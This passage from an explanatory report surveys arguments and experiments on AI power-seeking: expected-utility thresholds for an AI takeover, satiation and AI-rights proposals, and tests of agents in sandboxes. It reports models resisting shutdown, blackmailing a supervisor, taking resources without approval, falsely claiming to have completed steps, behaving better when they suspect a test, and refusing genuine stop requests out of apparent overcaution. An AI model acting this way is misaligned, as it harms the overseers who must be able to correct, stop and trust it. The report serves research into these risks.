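Carlsmith expects companies to build agents that meet these conditions or come close, because a good assistant has to make plans, carry them out and care about the results. He is less sure about the third set, which concerns incentives. The agent's best plan for taking power must be better, by its own standards, than its best plan for doing without. He illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Four things affect her choice:

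| What matters | In the employee's case |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction: how good the alternative is | How much she likes her job, her salary and her present life |
| Ambition: how much she values what she would gain | How much she wants $10 million if she has to live abroad under a false name |
| Inhibition: how much she dislikes what she would have to do | How much she minds lying and stealing |
| Failure aversion: how much she dislikes the results of failing | How much she fears the police |

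Her employer can work on any of these. It can pay her more, improve its security or hire people who think stealing is wrong. Societies reduce crime similarly, by making it difficult and teaching children not to commit it. Carlsmith thinks AI researchers have concentrated too much on two extremes: systems with motives so good that people could trust them with any amount of power, and systems with so few options that their motives wouldn't matter.

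### How likely does success have to be?

Suppose that taking power is worth 1 to an agent if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that cooperating is worth c. If the chance of success is p, trying to take power has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore try only if:

p > c

Suppose taking power is worth 1 to an agent if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If cooperating is worth 0.95, taking power serves the agent better only if its chance of success is above 95%. But suppose the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, and would get all of them by taking power and 1% of them by cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 0.01, so the agent needs only a better than 1% chance of success.

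An agent may instead care more about its first resources than about later ones. If its utility is the square root of its share, a 1% share is worth √0.01, or 0.1, and it needs a better than 10% chance. For this agent, going from nothing to 1% is worth as much as going from 81% to 100%. The table shows the chance of success that three kinds of agent would need to exceed:

| Share from cooperating | Utility proportional to share | Utility is square root of share | Agent needs only 1% |
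|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 100% |

An agent that needs only 1% of all resources gains nothing by taking the rest, even if it is certain to succeed. An agent whose utility is proportional to its share of resources would try to take everything even with a very low chance of success, unless people gave it a large share.

Carlsmith's other two factors make the agent more cautious. Let k be how much it minds what it would have to do to succeed, and let f be how much worse failure is than 0. Taking power is then worth 1 − k if it succeeds and −f if it fails, so the agent will try only if p(1 − k) − (1 − p)f is greater than c. Rearranging gives:

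p > (c + f) ÷ (1 − k + f)

Suppose the employee values the stolen money at 1 and her present life at 0.6, and minds lying and stealing by 0.2, so that success is worth 0.8 to her. If getting caught were worth 0, she would need more than a 75% chance of success (0.6 ÷ 0.8) to prefer stealing. If it were worth −0.4, she would need more than an 83% chance (1 ÷ 1.2). Her chance is 50%, so she stays in her job. If she minded lying and stealing by more than 0.4, she wouldn't steal even if she were certain to succeed.

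Much of the early writing about AI risk imagined a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Carlsmith observes that this makes the comparison much simpler, because such a system needn't worry about failure and could probably succeed without doing anything it minded. It would take power whenever cooperating was worth noticeably less than 1. With a 99% chance of success, even the agent that gets 0.95 by cooperating would take power. Tarsney expects this near-absolute power to tempt most agents.

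Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have such an advantage if AI improved very quickly. But he doesn't think it inevitable, because other AI systems would be nearly as capable by then, and some of them would be helping to guard the first one. He also suspects that inhibitions could still prevent a takeover. A system that refused to kill might find another way to take over, but it would have far fewer ways if it also refused to lie, manipulate or hack.

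AI systems that people rely on to guard one another might instead act together. But systems with different goals would have to share what they gained. If controlling all resources were worth 1 to a system, and smaller shares were worth proportionally less, an equal split among five systems would be worth only 0.2 to each. A system that could get 0.05 by cooperating with people would then need a better than 25% chance of success to benefit from joining the others, compared with 5% if it could keep everything. It would also have to trust the other four. Copies of a single model might avoid both problems if they all wanted the same outcome.

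### Is power rivalrous?

These calculations assume that the agent has to take power from someone, but Tarsney describes a case in which nobody has to. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and they all want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so meek that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore get any pizza by suggesting it, and so has absolute power over the order.

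Each friend does have this power, but only while the others are willing to defer, much as Dan's success depended on the dictator's opinions. If one friend starts insisting on anchovies, the others can no longer get whatever they ask for. Tarsney concludes that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. A friend who wants mushrooms can then be sure of getting them only if the others can't prevent it.

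To measure this, Stavrianos and Turner extend POWER to games with several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. They hold everyone else's behaviour fixed and calculate how well one player could do with her best response, averaged over the goals she might have. A member of a project team has the most POWER if her colleagues do whatever helps her, and the least if they sabotage everything she tries.

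The main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what another loses. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER adds up to at least this total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making her best response to the others. This is because a player's best response gets her at least as much as what she is doing now, and the players' current rewards add up to the total. The sum of what they could get is therefore at least as large, and it is larger if any player could do better by changing her strategy.

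Suppose Eve and Finn each show one side of a coin. Eve wins £1 if the coins match, and Finn wins £1 if they don't. If both always show heads, Eve wins every time, so her POWER is 1. Finn's POWER is also 1, because he could win every time by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although they are playing for only £1. If they toss their coins instead, neither can expect to win more than half the time, so each has a POWER of ½ and the sum is 1.

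Stavrianos takes the theorem to suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents become more skilled. Two beginners at chess may both have a way to win, because each leaves openings for the other, but two perfect players can't. Some agents still gain from becoming more skilled. Finn's POWER of 1 does him no good while he always shows heads, because he loses every round. But Eve loses half of her POWER because Finn stops making this mistake. People could lose power to AI systems in the same way if they have it only because nobody has yet noticed how to get round them.

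Constant-sum games are an extreme case. At the other extreme, where all players have the same goal, Stavrianos suspects that everyone can have as much POWER as she would if all the others set out to help her. Dealings between people and AI systems will usually fall somewhere in between, and he leaves open how much rivalry to expect there. (Turner's website now carries a copy of Stavrianos's post with the same warning about rewards that Turner attached to his own theorems.)

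### Giving AI systems what is cheap to give

If people and AI systems can both gain from cooperating, people could try to make cooperation worth more to the systems than taking power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests starting with unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy. For example, if an AI system wants high scores from whoever grades its work, its developers could promise it high scores for as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

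The proposal compares such preferences to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat, so stable societies give people honest ways to get food. It also compares AI systems to dogs. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less obedient when the trainer can't see it and a spilled bag of food is nearby. AI systems that do safety research too complicated for people to check are more like the unsupervised dog, so it would be better if they had no unsatisfied preferences of this kind.

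Developers would first have to find out how large a payment is enough to make the system prefer cooperating. They would offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral result the other 1% of the time, and adjust the payment until the system was roughly indifferent. The payment would then be worth 0.99 to it, on a scale where the neutral result is 0 and the thing it wants most is 1. If the system wants nothing else, it would need a better than 99% chance of success before it tried to take power to get that thing.

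This works only if the system believes that the developers will pay. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that they will, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, so it would be indifferent between cooperating and trying to take power with an 89% chance of success. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will pay, that threshold falls to just under 50%. The system has some reason to doubt developers, because they control much of what it sees and can alter what it believes. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to keep their promises openly, even in experiments.

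A system might also have reasons not to reveal what it wants. Redwood Research offered a version of this choice to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, and when it did choose, it chose a donation to charity. It may have had no hidden preferences, but a system that expected its developers to disapprove of its preferences might have given the same answer.

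The system could also become less useful. If it keeps working after its code has failed ten tests because it wants a high score, it may give up sooner when it is sure of its score. The proposal allows for a small bonus for good work, and developers could measure any loss before using the system widely. On the other hand, a system that otherwise wants to help might do better work if it no longer had a reason to make bad work look good.

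The proposal can do little about an agent with unlimited goals. A system that wants to control as much of the world as possible is like the agent with proportional utility, and a small gift won't dissuade it from taking power. A system may also overestimate its chance of taking power successfully, and the developers' lottery wouldn't reveal this because they tell the system the lottery's odds.

Satisfying some of a hostile system's preferences might even make it more dangerous. Redwood Research points out that a government can become less stable by feeding people who oppose it, since they then have more time and energy to organise a rebellion. But satisfying preferences can also give a system less reason to attempt a takeover. Suppose a system gets nine tenths of its utility from high scores and one tenth from controlling its developers, and that a successful takeover would give it both while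 a failed one would give it neither. If it now gets half the scores it wants, cooperating is worth 0.45, so a takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 45%. If the developers give it all the scores it wants, cooperating is worth 0.9, and the chance must be above 90%.

In this calculation, satisfying the system makes it safer because it has more to lose. But the calculation assumes a fixed chance of success, and a system that lacks only control may put all its spare effort into getting it, which could raise that chance. The system also risks nothing by sabotage that its developers would never detect. Satiation is therefore a better idea for a system whose unintended preferences mostly take few resources to satisfy, and developers would need good evidence that a system is like this before relying on satiation.

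### Contracts and property for AI systems

A more ambitious proposal would give AI systems legal rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider systems with roughly human ability and goals that people don't share. Under present law, a company that owns such a system may delete or retrain it at will. The system therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down.

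Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting a system down or retraining it. The payoffs are only illustrative:

| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI systems leave people alone** | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

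If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. If people keep the peace, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. They therefore do better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true of people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and threats of punishment don't help, because the AI systems already expect people to shut them down.

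The obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted, but this works only if there is enough for people and the systems to share. Suppose people can still make the systems work for them, and get 3,500 from obedient systems while the systems get 1,500. The systems will obey, because fighting back would bring them only 1,000. People will also prefer this to leaving the systems alone, which would bring people 3,000. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the systems would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People would also give something up every time they respected the right, so AI systems would have reason to doubt that people would keep respecting it.

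Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which corporations already have. A contract not to fight would be worthless, since the winner of a war could ignore the courts. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 from each bargain, so after 1,667 bargains it has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

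They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more bargains were needed. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If each bargain counts for 99.9% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − 0.999), or 3,000, so attacking is better. Trade is better only if the figure is above 99.94%. The choice depends on how much both sides expect from the future, as it does for the boss in Baker and colleagues' theory who promises not to overrule her subordinate. An AI model whose owner plans to replace it in six months has little future trade to lose.

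Suspicion can also prevent trade. Even when peace is worth more than 5,000 to each side, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. If peace is worth 6,000, cooperating is better only if the chance that the other side will attack is below 50%. If peace is worth 10,000, cooperating is better as long as that chance is below about 83%. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems legal rights would help here too, because it would show them that people meant to cooperate.

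There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading now have less religious conflict than other cities. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had broadly similar abilities, whereas an AI system might eventually do everything better than people can.

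An AI system that is better than people at every task could still gain from trading with them. Suppose an hour of computing lets the system do research worth £1,000 or complete ten server repairs, while a person needs an hour for one repair. Each repair costs the system £100 of research, so it gains by paying a person less than £100 to do one. If its research becomes ten times as valuable, it gains by paying anything less than £1,000. Economists call this comparative advantage. Comparative advantage stops protecting people if computing becomes so plentiful that the system has time for everything, or if the energy that keeps a person alive would be worth more to the system than her work. Salib and Goldstein accept both limits.

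### When one side is getting stronger

Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. But a bargain that suits both sides today may not suit them both once one side has become stronger.

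Now suppose people expect the AI systems' chance of winning to rise to 90%. The systems could then expect 72% from a war and would accept no less in a peaceful division, leaving people with at most 28%. People might therefore prefer to fight now, while they can still expect 40%. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. An AI system that expected people to replace it with a more obedient one would have a similar reason to act early.

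Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can avoid the trap by creating more to share. If trade tripled total resources before the balance of power shifted, 28% of the new total would be worth 84% of what exists today, and people would do much better by waiting than by fighting now. But they would need to get a good deal, and after the shift the AI systems might offer them little more than 8% of the new total, which is all people could then expect from a war. That 8% would be worth about 24% of what exists today, so people would have done better to fight at the start.

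Rights could also speed up the shift, since an AI system with property could buy computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves or to keep their activities private, and would heavily penalize systems that tried to become too powerful to govern. They argue that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. In their model, systems that pose a real threat will almost certainly attack if they have no rights, and systems that people can easily control wouldn't become dangerous just by owning things.

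The second claim is true partly by definition, because they say a system that needed only money to become a threat was never easy to control. Lawmakers would have to decide which systems to give rights to without knowing for certain which ones were easy to control. If they gave property to a system that people could otherwise have kept under control, they might create the rival they were trying to make peace with.

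Trade can give an AI system the resources it wants, but those resources also make it better able to fight. Redwood Research avoids this problem by giving AI systems things that don't make them more powerful, such as high scores, but these won't satisfy a system that always wants more resources.

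## Do current AI agents seek power when tested?

Researchers test whether today's AI agents seek power by giving them a task and seeing whether they act to gain or keep more power than it requires. Power here means anything that helps an agent do things, including computing resources, access to other systems, freedom from supervision and its own continued operation. Nobody can yet run these tests on an AI system that could overpower humanity.

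Suppose a manager asks an agent to set up an account for a new employee. The agent may need administrator access to do this, and using it is part of the job. If the agent also gives itself a permanent administrator account, it may be seeking power, but the tester has to check three things first:

1. The task didn't require the extra access.
2. Nobody asked the agent to take it, for example by telling it to play a character who would.
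3. The instructions were clear. An agent that must finish by Friday and must also accept any limit on its access may not know which instruction comes first.

The agent might still have made a mistake or followed a habit from its training. The tester can check whether it took the access as a means to an end by removing the benefit of the access and seeing if the agent still takes it. Even this would only show that the agent sought power for one task. Instrumental convergence is a claim about a very wide range of final goals, and these tests usually give the agent its goal in the instructions.

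### An agent in charge of a computer

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven AI models in charge of a computer isolated from the outside world. Each model did a series of ten maintenance tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge then searched the records for actions that gained resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed.

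The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of them, leaving 40 cases, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.28% and 1.54%. Gemini's figure is probably too high. The model often finished one task and started the next on the list before anyone had asked, guessing at what it was supposed to do, and Azarm and colleagues think some of this was confusion rather than strategy.

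The low rates are only informative if the judge can recognise power-seeking. To test this, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its role and ignore signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that the judge can catch obvious cases, but a model told to seek power will probably do so openly, so the test doesn't show whether the judge can catch subtler ones. The researchers also reviewed only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge hadn't flagged, and assumed that the rest were harmless. If the judge missed power-seeking in 1% of those 2,749 tasks, the number of tasks with power-seeking would rise from 40 to about 67, or 2.4% of all tasks, which is still low.

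In two of the conditions, the researchers threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. A model with a strong drive to survive should misbehave more under this threat, but the judge flagged 1% of tasks with only the threat added and 2% with nothing added. With ten runs per model in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate was too low and openly explained that it was doing so to get above 70%.

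### Shortcuts that help with the job

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests more directly whether agents seek power as a means. It uses seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running when the budget is nearly used up. The agent can cut costs and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

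Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts. A program checked what each agent had changed, so the results depended little on interpreting the agent's motives. Agents took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, each taking it in about 17% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it.

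The versions differed in ways that help to explain the behaviour:

| Version of the task | Attempts in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure can't finish the task | 17.6% |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, task critically important | 1.9% |
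| Shortcut forbidden, task critically important, agent faces permanent termination | 1.4% |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. Permission was the same in both versions, so this suggests that agents took the shortcut because it was useful. Telling agents that the task was critical, or that they faced termination, made no clear difference.

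Not all 86 cases count as power-seeking by the standard above. The rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of them and were vague in another 14. The remaining versions had 54 cases in 1,050 attempts, also 5.1%. Some of the shortcuts have little to do with power, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included them for comparison.

The agents' behavior looked more like an effort to finish the task than a plot to gain power. Reviewers could connect the shortcut to the task in 83 cases, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official procedure first. When the cloud budget fell short and the official procedure couldn't fix it, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

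Small changes also made agents take the shortcut less often. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took it in 13 of 18 attempts when the official procedure was blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 when they instead gave agents an approved way to report that they were stuck.

### Refusing to stop, or not knowing whether to

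Two experiments from 2025 drew wide attention to AI models resisting shutdown. In one, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In the other, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

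These models had conflicting instructions, since they couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether this conflict explained the resistance. When they gave three leading models clearer instructions, the resistance disappeared, even when the instructions said that a better system would replace the model.

This finding undermines the idea that the models' drive to survive would override their instructions. It weakens Omohundro's argument less, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems has the same kind of reason as his chess robot. But for these models in this situation, a clear instruction outweighed that reason.

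An agent may also doubt that a request to stop is genuine. In one part of the SysAdmin experiment, the researchers sent models a security alert, with an agreed code, ordering them to abandon a task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts because it suspected an impostor, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking. Including them would have made both models' power-seeking rates far higher, though mostly because of behaviour that looks like misplaced caution.

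*ShutdownMod*, a later study by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), let agents settle such doubts by checking a digital signature that proved who had sent a request to stop. They inserted the request at various points in records of programming work and ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of standard programming tasks, 3.6% on another called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real software developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

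Without the signature, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 23% instead of zero. Much of the apparent resistance to shutdown therefore seems to depend on whether the agent can tell who is asking. Some suspicion is useful, because an attacker can easily disable an agent that stops for anybody. When Biyani and colleagues hid false requests to stop in files that agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one, and Qwen for none.

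Doubt about whether the request was genuine can't explain every refusal, because about 61% of the failures to comply in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that it was. One agent running Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, checked the signature and still postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. Other failures look like mistakes, since in nearly a fifth of the failures in these sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

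### Decisions about the agent itself

Agents resist more often when someone asks them to decide their own future. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 142 scenarios in which a simulated person asks an agent to make such a decision. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report that its own dose checks are faulty, and the report will get it deactivated. The person leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more.

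Zhang and colleagues found that agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time across 15 models and 6,944 conversations. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. They count anything an agent does to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, even a protest followed by compliance. In 70% of the cases they counted, the step the person needed never happened.

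These rates don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the basic scenarios combine eight pressures that might encourage self-preservation. For example, the agent may learn that it faces permanent deletion and that nobody will review what it does. The researchers lowered one pressure at a time in 12 of the scenarios to see which mattered. When the agent faced restrictions instead of deletion, the share of conversations in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%, the largest change. Telling the agent that an outsider would read the full record made no significant difference.

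In the two earlier experiments, by contrast, threats of termination had little effect. The threat may matter more here because the decision itself determines what happens to the agent. In the cloud-budget task, taking another team's credits is mainly a way to keep the service running.

The rate was highest, at 69%, when people asked agents to give up access or computing resources, the kind of decision closest to power-seeking. It was near the middle when people asked agents to accept shutdown. The exact order is uncertain because some kinds of decision appear in only two scenarios.

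An agent that resists may be protecting itself, its task or other people. To separate these motives, Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different consequences:

| What the agent has to do | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples honestly to train a lie detector | 21% if the detector will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
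| Answer a knowledge test correctly | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Delete its own memory | 54% if the memory holds a free clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% if it doesn't |
| Apply a rule that removes a service to save money | 64% if the service is an ordinary tool | 51% if the service is the agent |

The first two pairs suggest that agents sometimes act dishonestly to protect themselves. The case of the clinic's notes suggests another motive, since someone could refuse to destroy the only copy of medical notes without caring about power. In the last pair, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves.

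The definition also includes some behaviour that many people would welcome. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of the cases counted, it handed the decision back to the person. Without these cases, its rate would be about 35%. Zhang and colleagues count them as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, although they accept that handing it back can be reasonable.

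In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step. A tester who read only the conversation could mistake either for obedience.

This is a reason for caution about tests that record only what models recommend. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) is one such test. It gave 23 models the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether the newer, slightly better one should replace the older. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model showed bias if it recommended keeping the old system in the first role but switching to the new one in the second.

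Thirteen of the 23 models favoured themselves in both roles in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%, and Grok 4 Fast without step-by-step reasoning in 77.7%. A model that answered by tossing a coin would favour itself in both roles 25% of the time and vote against itself in both roles another 25%. Migliarini and colleagues found that real models hardly ever voted against themselves in both roles, so chance can't explain the high scores.

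It is less clear that the bias reflects a drive for self-preservation, since a model may argue for whichever system it has been asked to play. The researchers also asked models to judge the two systems from outside. These judgments were closer to the ones models gave when playing the proposed replacement than when playing the system in use, so the bias arises mainly when a model plays the system that would be replaced. This doesn't rule out role-play as the explanation.

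Reasoning reduced the bias. One Qwen model's rate was 77% in its ordinary version and 33% in the version trained to reason before answering. Describing the new system as a refined version of the old one lowered these rates to 68% and 17%, and mentioning a competitor raised them by about five points. Telling the models to accept replacement reduced the rates to 32% and 3%. But a low rate doesn't always mean good judgement. In a test with real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores.

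### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave better if it realises it is being tested. Zhang and colleagues report that in the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said the situation was a test. Because the model reached these conclusions itself, other differences between the runs might explain part of the gap.

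Researchers have also told models that they are in a test, with mixed results. Migliarini and colleagues found that this lowered the rate for the reasoning version of the Qwen model from 33% to 20%, but made almost no difference to the ordinary version. In SURVAIVAL, a similar notice reduced self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. In 95% of the conversations that the researchers could check, Kimi K3 wrote in its private reasoning that it was probably in a test, and it still showed self-preservation in 29% of them. An agent that thinks the scenario isn't real may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may act out the story it has been given.

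Agents don't always say when they suspect a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they can't tell how many agents noticed the test and didn't mention it. A more realistic test should reduce this problem. Biyani and colleagues used two other AI models to estimate the chance that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged at least 95% for both sets of standard tasks, 79% for the developers' sessions, and 81% for genuine use. On average, then, the models rated the developers' sessions as no more likely to be tests than transcripts of genuine use were.

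Anthropic's latest system card, a report on a model's safety tests, suggests that the problem is growing. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

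### From small oversteps to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But he thinks this is weak evidence that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He focuses mainly on Schlatter's experiment, which he considers the most comprehensive of its kind. The experiment involved no serious harm, tested a single task, found stubborn resistance mostly in one model out of thirteen, and used instructions that other researchers could improve.

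He wrote this in June 2026, and the objection about relying on a single task is weaker now that SysAdmin, ShutdownMod and SURVAIVAL have covered many more. But some of the newer results support his argument, since a few models still account for much of the misbehaviour and clearer requests still remove a lot of it. His point about harm is also strong, because an agent that borrows another team's credits to finish a job may be no more willing to disempower humanity than an employee who does the same.

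Small rates can still matter when agents do a lot of work. An agent that oversteps in 1% of tasks has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 tasks, if the tasks are independent. Most of these oversteps might be trivial, but some agents have already affected people outside a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had given the model internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. This doesn't show that power was the model's goal, since it may have been trying only to complete the exercise. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version rated the risk of catastrophic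 harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", partly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

People who worry about catastrophe can also reply that current agents may behave well because they can't do much. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate of power-seeking in SysAdmin, but it also gave up early on difficult tasks. Across all seven models, the rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 steps and 1% on those that took five or fewer. Some of this difference may reflect Gemini's confusion. Still, no task in that experiment allowed more than 25 steps, and companies want agents that can work for days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its own assessment is limited because models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

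So far, more advanced models haven't generally done worse on these tests. Gemini 4 Argon showed far less self-preservation than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates in SURVAIVAL. Better training may explain this, which would give developers some reason for optimism. If newer models are also better at spotting tests, part of the improvement may disappear in real use, although the SURVAIVAL results suggest that test awareness had only a modest effect.

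The tests also don't show what agents would do with goals of their own. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that picked up a harmful goal in training might resist shutdown more than one that only wants to finish its user's task. There is some evidence that agents' values affect how they behave. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of 25 agents that had to share scarce resources, and used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values. Without benevolence, the population quickly collapsed, and changes to the most influential values led some agents to deceive others and seek power. This fits Thorstad's view that agents' behavior depends on their values, but it also means that developers have to get those values right.

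Tarsney's results suggest that agents that pass these tests might still seek near-absolute power if they had the chance. Testers can't safely offer an agent that much power, so they would have to fake the opportunity, and an agent capable of using it might also be able to recognize that it's fake.

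## Can AI systems shape outcomes without holding office?

Many people already ask AI systems for advice, though few would give one near-absolute power. Like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's theory, an adviser has no formal authority but may have real authority if it knows more than the person who decides. An AI system can get real authority this way even if it has no goals of its own.

### An adviser that anyone can overrule

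Suppose Priya hires engineers for a company. An AI system ranks 400 applications and summarises the top ten, and she interviews those applicants. Only she has the right to hire, and she can reject all ten, but the system has in effect rejected the other 390. If it marks people down for gaps in their careers, she may never find out, because she never reads the applications it rejected.

A system can also gain real authority by working faster than anyone can review its work. Suppose it settles 600 insurance claims an hour, and a reviewer who can reverse any of its decisions needs two minutes to check each one. She can check 30 an hour, or 5%. If the system gets 1% of claims wrong, it will make about 18 mistakes in three hours, and she will see about one. She could catch more by checking only suspicious claims, but she may have to rely on the system to flag them.

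People who work with AI agents accept most of what the agents propose. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

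A high approval rate doesn't prove influence, as the example of the FDA's advisory committees shows. A programmer may approve a command an AI suggests because she was about to type it herself. To measure influence, researchers have to change the advice and see whether the decisions change.

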